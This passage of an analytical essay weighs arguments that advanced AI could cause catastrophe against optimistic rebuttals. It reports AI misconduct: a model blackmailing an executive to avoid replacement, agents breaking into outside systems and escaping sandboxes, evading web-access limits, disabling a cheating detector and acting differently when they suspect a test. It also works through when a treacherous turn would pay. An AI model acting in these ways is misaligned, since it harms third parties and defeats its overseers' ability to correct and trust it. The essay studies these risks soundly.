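The test is worth making even if the agent doubts it will work. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it thinks there is a 5% chance that the camera is what counts. If that's right, the paper earns an extra 0.4 per step, or 400 in total, so the expected gain is 20. If it's wrong, the agent loses at most one step's reward.

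Both papers give reasons to doubt that the agent would just sit in front of its piece of paper and bother nobody. Ring and Orseau found that under reasonable conditions, their reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. Once its reward is perfect, only an interruption can lower it. If the chance of an interruption is 1% per year, the reward lasts 100 years on average. If the agent can cut that chance to 0.1%, the reward lasts 1,000 years. People are an obvious threat because they might take away the paper. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would keep using more resources to make its reward safer, and would compete with people for those resources.

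Their argument assumes, among other things, that the agent plans far ahead, loses little by testing, and has enough options to gain control of its reward. An agent that cared only about the next hour would gain almost nothing from protecting its reward for a century. The argument also applies only to systems that aim at reward, and Turner doubts that training usually produces such systems.

Selection by score can favor tampering even if no system wants reward, as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled its cheating detector showed.

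### Designs that don't maximize

If the trouble comes from pushing an imperfect objective to the limit, designers could build systems that stop earlier, but limiting the goal is not enough to achieve this. Bostrom imagines an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips. If the agent maximizes its probability of success, it might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, because it could always become slightly more certain that the count was correct.

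A satisficer avoids this by accepting any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95% chance of producing the 32 paperclips. It gives up any value above the threshold. It also gives little protection, because seizing a factory meets the 95% threshold as easily as using the machine on the workbench. Its safety depends on how it chooses among the plans that pass, which the threshold does not determine. For this reason, Turner and Tadepalli's theorems cover some satisficers.

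Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a way to choose among plans that score well. The designers start with a source of plans they consider fairly safe, such as the things a human worker might do. The system ranks these plans by expected score and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was in the source. If one human plan in a million would be disastrous, the quantilizer's risk of picking a disastrous plan is at most one in 10,000. A maximizer would choose a disastrous plan every time if it had the highest score.

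That guarantee limits what the system can achieve. If only one human plan in a billion would lead to a cure for some disease, the quantilizer has at most one chance in ten million of choosing it. Picking from a smaller top fraction would raise the chance of a cure and the chance of disaster by the same factor. The risks also add up. A system that ran a one in 10,000 risk of disaster on each of 10,000 independent decisions would have a 63% chance of at least one. The guarantee provides little protection if the original plans are not safe, or if nobody knows what a typical human would do in a completely new situation.

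Self-improvement makes designs such as satisficers and quantilizers harder to maintain. A satisficer asked to build a successor has no reason to make it another satisficer, since a maximizer might also meet the threshold. In a loop that keeps whichever system scores highest, a quantilizer will usually lose to a maximizer, because it passes up the highest-scoring plan by design.

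## Why might it end in catastrophe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument for catastrophe in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and much of their case follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, people will lose the ability to correct, stop or replace it, and will then die out.

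The argument has four main premises:

1. Training does not reliably give a system the objective its makers intended.
2. A capable system with some other objective would gain by hiding the mismatch.
3. Once a system is far more capable than people, they get no second attempt to fix it.
4. A system with the wrong objective and that much power would leave people little or nothing to live on.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case, adds that a superintelligence would pursue its goals persistently, because long tasks require it. A chess engine changes its plan whenever its opponent blocks it, but it never stops trying to win. A system able to run a ten-year engineering project would need the same persistence, and people who tried to switch it off would be another obstacle to the project.

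None of these premises requires a solved environment. Training can go wrong at any level of capability, and a system only needs to understand its own situation to see why hiding might help it. To leave people without a second attempt, it would only have to beat them, and any AI systems helping them, at the contests that decide who is in control. The last premise requires the same superiority, plus an objective that puts the system in competition with people for resources.

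The book's title, however, would be literally true only if the system had something close to a solved environment. A system that is merely superior can start from a weak position, misjudge people or have a flaw they can exploit, as KataGo did. Superiority alone therefore doesn't justify the words "anyone" and "everyone". The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of the book's case but also complains that the book claims more than it proves.

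### What training leaves open

Nobody writes an objective into a neural network. Training rewards outputs that score well, and several different objectives can produce the same outputs. A model that aimed to help people and one that aimed at high grades from human graders would do the same useful work until the second could get high grades another way. MIRI expects training based on human grades to break down on work too difficult for the graders to check.

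Researchers call choosing a good objective "outer alignment" and getting a chosen objective into a system "inner alignment". MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because a carefully worded objective doesn't help developers who can't get it into the system. It draws an analogy to natural selection, which favored people who left descendants. People nevertheless ended up caring about sweet and fatty food, which used to be a sign of good nutrition, and they invented junk food once they had the technology.

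Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the analogy. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that evolution can only select genomes, which contain almost nothing of what a brain learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

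They also dispute the book's examples of AI systems with "alien drives", which include blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and a chatbot that praised Hitler. These are all human vices, as we would expect from systems that learn from human writing.

The criticism of the evolution analogy is sound. Evolution shows that a selection process can produce minds that aim at something other than what it selected for, but not how often training will do so. Comparing training to upbringing is also only an analogy, and it offers limited reassurance, since people who grow up in the same culture include fraudsters and tyrants. A reader's comment on the essay adds that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous, so the argument doesn't need alien preferences. Cases of cheating are good evidence for the modest version of the premise, that training is unreliable. There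 is no similarly good evidence for the book's stronger claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

### When hiding pays

Bostrom's agent that calculates digits of pi cooperates with people only as long as this serves its goal. When such an agent stops cooperating, it makes what he later called a "treacherous turn". The timing depends on the agent's prospects.

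Suppose a system's attempt to take control would have a 5% chance of success now and a 60% chance in a year, and a failed attempt would rule out another. If there is a 20% chance that its developers will discover or replace it during the year, waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% chance, so it does better to behave well for now. But if developers were 95% likely to replace it with a model that didn't share its objective, waiting would give it only a 3% chance, so it would do better to try at once. People would then probably see a failed attempt while the system was still weak.

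An alignment researcher uses this point in the discussion of *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*. For the plan to stay hidden through many generations, each model would have to care about little except an eventual takeover and be content to let a later model carry it out. The researcher finds this very unlikely. Another participant replies that models with the same ultimate goal might not mind which of them achieved it. The disagreement depends partly on whether successive models share goals, which nobody knows how to check.

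Barnett and colleagues have a simpler objection. A coworker who brings cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They argue that the same goes for a model that behaves well. But we already know a lot about our coworkers' motives, and researchers now have some specific evidence about models.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In a variant, the researchers told it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the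 situation was a test.

The experimenters deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 96% rate can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary office. The runs show that a model can take a harmful action nobody asked for when that action serves a goal, but they don't establish that it has a lasting wish to survive, since it might have been acting out the story the emails seemed to set up. The difference between 55.1% and 6.5% matters more for the argument, because it suggests that a test can understate bad behavior when the model recognizes that it is being tested.

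Other work suggests that developers can reduce such behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% of OpenAI o3's test runs to 0.4%. But the models also became more likely to mention that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may disappear in situations that don't look like tests. MIRI had warned that penalizing a system for suspicious reasoning could teach it to conceal it.

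### Unauthorized behavior in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's August report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

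If METR is right, the agents were pursuing something close to their developers' goal of a good test result, but the limits on how they could achieve it had too little influence on them. This is evidence for the premise that training doesn't reliably determine a system's objectives. It also makes it harder to dismiss the idea that many copies of a system could work together against instructions. It isn't evidence that the agents wanted power or had plans beyond the test. METR's reading depends partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them.

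OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. For that week OpenAI didn't realize its agents were responsible, so they had not needed to be very good at hiding.

The UK's AI Security Institute studied unauthorized behavior under more controlled conditions, testing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, The Next Web reported in September. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The rate of completed attacks depends on both willingness and skill. Both models could have attempted the attack equally often, with Astra succeeding 4.6 times as often. The results therefore show that the danger from this behavior grew between the two models, but not that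 Astra's objectives were worse.

Later that month, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorization in internal tests. A model could overstep those limits because it puts its goal first or because it misunderstands where they are, and the cause in this case isn't clear from the report. The decision shows that a developer can find a serious fault before release and give up a planned launch because of it, but not how many faults the same tests would miss. A model that hid its objective well would have passed them.

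### One attempt or many?

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a "before" period, when no AI system can kill everyone or resist correction, and an "after" period, when a superintelligence could do both. Safety then depends on the superintelligence never trying to do either, and engineers have to rely on methods they could test only in the "before" period.

The book's online supplement compares this to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town, but Bob would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so you would learn little from his good behavior there. The difficulty is the lack of retries. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky says he does not claim that any alignment problem is unsolvable. His example is the sigmoid, a fragile function that most neural networks used for decades before researchers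 adopted a much simpler one that worked better. People aligning a superintelligence would be working with similarly fragile early methods, and they might not survive their first serious mistake.

Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between before and after. They expect AI systems to pass through a period when they are about as powerful as Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. In that period people will see failures and correct them, which is how cars and planes became safer and how language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The alignment researcher who doubted the long-hidden plan makes a similar point by extending the Bob analogy. There will be many Bobs, who start as interns and work up to running towns and provinces. If the last one turns out to be a tyrant, people will have "had many shots and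 missed them all".

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slow progress doesn't remove the problem. Someone who raises a dragon may have years of experience with it while it is small, but has only one chance to learn what it does when it is strong enough to burn the city. In the comments on *The Problem* on the LessWrong forum, a defender of the argument imagines 24 things that change between the time when an AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe and the time when it is strong enough. Careful developers might see early signs of 12 of them and foresee another 6, leaving 6 they haven't prepared for. If each of these had a 90% chance of being harmless, there would be a 53% chance that all of them were.

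A critic in the same thread accepts that some risk will always remain but denies that this makes failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. The change of setting matters only if it affects the thing being tested. The critic identifies one case where it clearly would, an AI system that is working against its testers. Such a system would behave well only while it was unable to win.

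The disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether AI systems make honest mistakes or adjust their behavior to what they can get away with. If the mistakes are honest, gradual progress gives people many attempts to get things right, and Barnett and colleagues are right to compare it to aviation. But if systems adjust their behavior, people can't rehearse the most important attempt, when a system could get away with misbehaving. The blackmail experiment and the results on test awareness suggest that current models adjust their behavior in this way to some extent, though crudely enough for researchers to notice.

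Events in 2026 also weaken the claim that developers will correct the failures they see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its controls. According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused most other work with its most capable models. OpenAI was catching failures and responding to them, as the critics predict, but its first corrections did not prevent the next failure.

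### What fast self-improvement adds

Everything so far could happen even with slow progress. Ord lists several ways recursive self-improvement would increase the danger. It would probably speed up the development of dangerous capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would take away the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. A single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could also become far more powerful than they are.

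If capability doubles every year and a developer releases a model every three months, each model is about 1.2 times as capable as the one before. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, each is eight times as capable. When a six-month safety study is finished, the newest models would then be 64 times as capable as the ones it began with, instead of 1.4 times. A developer with a six-month lead over a rival on the same path would also be 64 times as capable as the rival, instead of 1.4 times.

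Speed is one danger of recursive self-improvement. Another is that as developers hand more of the work to AI systems, fewer of the checks on a new model are independent of the models before it. If three independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw in a new model, the chance that all of them miss it is one in a thousand. If the reviewers are three copies of the AI system that built the model, they may all miss it for the same reason, and the chance could be as high as 10%. If that system is misaligned, it might also leave the flaw in on purpose.

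Critics doubt that AI will ever improve itself that rapidly. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. People, not AI models, invented every major new architecture from 2023 to 2025. Progress was also getting more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to about $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

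The MMLU figures are poor evidence because scores can't go above 100%. A rise from 60% to 76.1% removes 40% of a model's errors, and a rise from 90% to 93.6% removes 36%, so the gain can fall from 16.1 points to 3.6 even when the improvement is nearly the same. El Louadi also wrote before METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Still, nobody has seen a loop that sustains itself. That is a reason not to treat an explosion as certain, but it doesn't weaken the four premises, since people could also lose control of a system they had built slowly.

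Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that physical experiments would limit the speed even if the loop worked. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, models an agent that has to choose which ideas to test. With probability β it picks one that works, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r work. Its chance of success per test is

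β + (1 − β) · r

If one in ten ideas works, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests, and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 19%. The cleverer agent is therefore 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good ideas get rarer, but can't exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1). In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best available idea took about 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long. In a purely digital setting, requiring outside approval for some steps cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

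The ninefold cap follows from assuming that intelligence only helps in choosing among existing ideas, and that every test takes the same time whoever runs it. MIRI expects a superintelligence to get around slow tests by using simulation and careful planning, as designers of space probes do, and by using tiny machines or microbes for quick experiments. Neither side has evidence about how far this could go. MIRI imagines a nation of scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do about 200 years of thinking every week, but MIRI counts this as 200 years of scientific progress. Luuk's objection makes that very doubtful in biology or engineering. The objection is much weaker for attacks on computer systems, which Luuk treats as an exception and where the incidents of 2026 took place.

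### From loss of control to extinction

MIRI describes three ways a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone without hating them. It could take the land, energy and materials people need to survive. It could kill people because they might build another superintelligence with different goals. Or its factories could multiply until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

Some economists' reasoning suggests a better outcome, because under the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains from trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. Suppose it takes $20 a day in food and energy to keep a person alive, and a machine does the same work for $1. The person then can't earn enough to live on. People could still live well if they owned land or shares, but only if something made the AI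 systems respect their property.

A commenter on *The Problem* thinks a world of many competing AI firms might get useful work out of misaligned systems, as markets and institutions already do with people who care only about themselves. The commenter argues that markets and institutions, rather than single powerful agents, have decided most outcomes for thousands of years. Other commenters answer that markets serve people because firms need them as workers and customers, and that markets have done much less for animals, whose labor nobody needs and who can't defend their land.

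The reply is a convincing argument against relying on markets alone, but it shows only that people would have no protection, not that a superintelligence would use everything they need. Predicting extinction therefore requires the further assumption that the system's objective doesn't include enough concern for people to make it leave them a share. Losing control doesn't depend on this assumption, and would itself be a catastrophe if nobody could reverse it.

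### Could anyone test the argument?

Barnett and colleagues' most general complaint is that the argument resembles theology. They say that it concerns beings that don't exist yet and that its defenders find every observation consistent with it, taking a model's misbehavior as confirmation and its good behavior as possible pretense.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or to be hiding a bad objective. If an aligned model would certainly pass our tests and a hiding one would pass 99% of the time, then a pass lowers the probability of hiding only from 50% to just under 50%. Defenders are right that good behavior would tell us little in this case. But the result depends almost entirely on the starting figure of 50%, which good behavior can't justify. Defenders have to support that figure with reasoning about how training works, and Lawfare's review of the book lists the difficulty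 of alignment among the questions that it leaves open.

A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objects that structural arguments can be good even before there is any data. Engineers do sometimes predict that a bridge will fail under a load it has never carried, but they can do so because they have tested the theory behind the prediction on other bridges. There is no comparable theory of how objectives form in neural networks.

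Parts of the argument can nevertheless be tested. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Researchers can repeat such experiments with stronger models and check whether training against deception still works when a model has no reason to suspect a test. If auditors kept finding planted objectives as models improved, there would be much less reason to worry that a model could hide its goals. But the developers in these experiments know what they planted, and no one has yet run the test on an objective that a model had acquired by itself and was capable enough to protect.

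## Why might it end well?

The case for catastrophe depends on all of its premises, so one sound objection to any of them would defeat it. Optimists have offered at least four, and people often run them together:

- People can train good objectives into AI systems and check the result, with help from other AI systems.
- Very intelligent systems will arrive at good values by themselves.
- Institutions, slow adoption and the difficulty of the physical world will keep AI from becoming powerful enough to take control.
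- A system that has met its goals will stop, or will leave people alone.

Evidence for one of these often does nothing for the others, so each needs its own test.

### Can AI help to align AI?

If AI speeds up the building of new models, safety research has to speed up too. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they help build their own successors. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the idea on ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests.

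For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could see one another's results, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing one and ignoring the rest. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scored 40%, where an ordinary average would give 57%. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as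 large.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a score or got a second try, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. In its summary, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for the humans, which is the average of six researchers. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that one person closed about two thirds of the gap without feedback. The study is good evidence that cheap, persistent search works where a score exists, but weaker evidence that the agents had better ideas.

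The trained models also scored lower on a standard test of following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor running on the same model as the agents found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents that retrained a model in the hope of a luckier score. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, and warns that future models might not.

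Another experiment came closer to what recursive self-improvement would require, because a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet was optimizing the same automated audit that supplied the final score, which the main experiments had held back as an independent check. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch's index.

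All of this depends on having tests for a model's faults. Suppose a model has 100 faults and tests exist for 90 of them. Agents that fix nine in ten of those leave 19 faults, and agents that fix all 90 still leave 10. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect some faults to appear only in stronger models or during days of independent work, where each trial is slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. They didn't test whether the good behavior survives long training on other tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes a study in which teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which is a concern because this method uses teams.

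### How well can developers check their models?

In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. It kept the new rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

The change followed several break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident, which staff found while collecting material for METR. A later search of 481 million found nothing else as serious. Anthropic admits its pre-release audits "did not warn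 us that misalignment of this severity was present". This is direct evidence against the claim that developers can already check what they have trained.

Newer Claude Mythos models have been less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed test environment. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

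Part of the improvement could come from models recognizing the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic barely estimates how this changed the model's behavior. As a rough check, if the same percentages applied to the sandbox scenarios and neither model ever escaped when it recognized a test, the escape rates in the remaining scenarios would be 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Mythos 5.1, still a large improvement. This calculation fails if the model often suspected a test without the auditors noticing.

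Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic considers several of these claims weaker for Mythos 5.2 but keeps the "low" rating because the rating had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but he worries that if Anthropic assesses each model by how it differs from the last, it could make many small concessions and end up relying on an argument that the evidence no longer supports.

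The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a third outside organization tested the model before release, but Anthropic wrote the assessment and sells the model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the break-ins on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked it back. The company has also warned, in a post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

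### Does intelligence lead to good values?

Some people expect a superintelligence to become good without any special training. The moral-realist version of this argument needs five claims:

1. Some moral statements are true whatever anyone wants or believes.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would discover them.
3. Recognizing a moral truth would give the system a motive to act on it.
4. That motive would outweigh its other goals.
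5. What morality requires would be good for people.

Many philosophers accept moral realism, and if reasoning can reveal moral truths, a better reasoner should find more of them. It is more doubtful that knowing these truths would motivate a machine to act on them. Motivational internalists think it would. They doubt that someone sincerely thinks eating meat is wrong if that person orders a steak without the slightest reluctance. Externalists answer that moral knowledge moves people only because they also want to be good, and a machine might lack that desire.

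Even if internalism is true, a machine may not be motivated to do what it judges to be right. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defended a version of internalism in which a person who judges an act to be right is either motivated to do it or irrational. A machine could be irrational in this sense and still plan brilliantly, like Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays.

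In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that about 60% of the ethicists they surveyed thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, not far below the other professors' 45%. The answers were self-reported, and human appetites may be a poor guide to machines, but moral belief was clearly a weak motive in this case.

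*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, tests more directly whether knowledge of ethics makes a machine behave well. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The retrained model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The training presumably didn't reduce the model's knowledge of ethics, so this knowledge didn't prevent the misaligned answers.

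*The Superwisdom Thesis* goes further than moral realism and argues that recognizing value is part of intelligence itself. On this view, a mind that can see why honeycomb is efficient must also see what is valuable in ethics, because separate faculties for the two would waste resources. To improve itself, the mind must tell better from worse, so it can't keep a destructive goal. It would preserve people because they are complex and because they create minds greater than their own.

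The argument rests on a confusion between being good *for a purpose* and being good. Hexagonal cells need about 7% less wall than square cells of the same area (not 15%, as the thesis states), whether the builder wants to store honey or lock up prisoners. A system could judge perfectly which designs serve its goal without ever questioning the goal. The complexity test also gives odd results. By that test, the malaria parasite seems to deserve protection because it has an elaborate life cycle in two hosts, and replacing people with something more complex might count as good.

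That also applies to the fifth claim. A machine that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might still not be safe for people. If morality required as much happiness as possible, for example, the machine might use our resources to support beings happier than we are.

Language models pick up human moral concepts along with their other abilities, and developers can build on those concepts. This is a reason to expect careful training to work, but it doesn't show that intelligence would make training unnecessary, which is a stronger claim with less support.

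### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing methods, building useful products, and adopting them. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Hospitals, banks and courts should be at least as slow to hand important decisions to AI, since mistakes there can do serious harm and the law restricts them.

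Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A brilliant system can do little if nobody gives it access, and companies can already limit what powerful agents do through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. They would put many safeguards outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can look for signs of fraud. If they are right, people don't need to align every model perfectly.

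Luuk gives a simple formula for the same intuition:

impact = I·K·C + K·C + C

Luuk's formula calculates a system's impact from its intelligence, its knowledge and its control, meaning the actions it can take, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If intelligence is 1 and knowledge and control are both 0.5, the impact is 1. Reducing intelligence to 0 lowers the impact to 0.75, while reducing control to 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.2. This difference partly reflects how Luuk chose to write the formula. The formula also treats control as something people set, although an intelligent system might gain more by breaking into other computers, so Luuk proposes requiring physical steps in important digital processes.

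The incidents of 2026 fit parts of this view. The break-ins at other organizations involved failures of ordinary precautions that people could correct in ordinary ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases with minimal real-world effects, including one in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Companies can also slow down. According to HuffPost Greece's article *Anthropic*, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved dozens of staff to security and monitoring. But the decision was voluntary, and the company can reverse it.

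Slow adoption is a weaker safeguard where AI companies adopt their own products. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use it on the day training ends. The self-improvement loop runs inside these companies, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests that little was slowing it down. Slow adoption also doesn't restrain systems that act without permission, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

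Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. Both sides agreed that very strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is thus mainly a forecast that the world will change slowly enough for people to adapt. It is much less reassuring to anyone who thinks a system could effectively solve its environment.

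### Would a satisfied system stop?

A machine might stop once it achieved its goal, as people stop eating when they are full, but that depends on the kind of goal. If a system's only goal is to deliver a translation by noon, nothing it does after noon can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to do anything more. A system whose goal is to produce as many translations as possible always has a reason to continue.

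Many goals are in between, because the system can achieve them but could later lose what it achieved. Suppose a system wants a painting to survive for 1,000 years. With a 0.1% risk of loss each year, the chance of success is 37%. Cutting the risk to a tenth raises the chance to 90%, another cut of the same proportion raises it to 99%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. If each cut requires the system to give up something it values as much as five percentage points of success, it will stop at 99%. If the painting is all it cares about, it will always have a reason to make the painting a little safer, perhaps by controlling anyone who might damage it.

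A satisfied system is therefore safe only if it can finish its goal and secure the result with few resources, or if nothing after some date counts toward its goal. It also has to do no harm before it finishes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm even though the test they were taking would end. Even a system that always stopped would keep people safe only for a while, because its owners would have more work for it or might replace it with one that kept going.

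Another version of the argument is that a powerful system would have to give up very little to spare us. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so a system that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that the billionaire Bernard Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 merely because it was the same tiny fraction of his wealth. Yudkowsky is right that a small loss doesn't give the system a reason to spare us, but if the loss is that small, even very slight concern for people might be enough. However, the calculation leaves out the early period, when Earth might be the only convenient source of materials and people could still get in the way.

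### What would success look like?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one of the best-known optimistic estimates in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This could include cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. His estimate already allows for delays from regulation, slow experiments and scarce data.

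Models have begun to save time on this scale in some tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The evidence in biology is more mixed. Mowshowitz quotes a test in which teams had 16 hours to plan a project with Mythos 5.2. Graders thought the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, but no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Faster planning also doesn't shorten a trial. If each discovery depended on a five-year trial of the one before, ten years would allow only two. Amodei's estimate therefore requires many projects to run in parallel, or early signs that reliably predict whether a treatment works.

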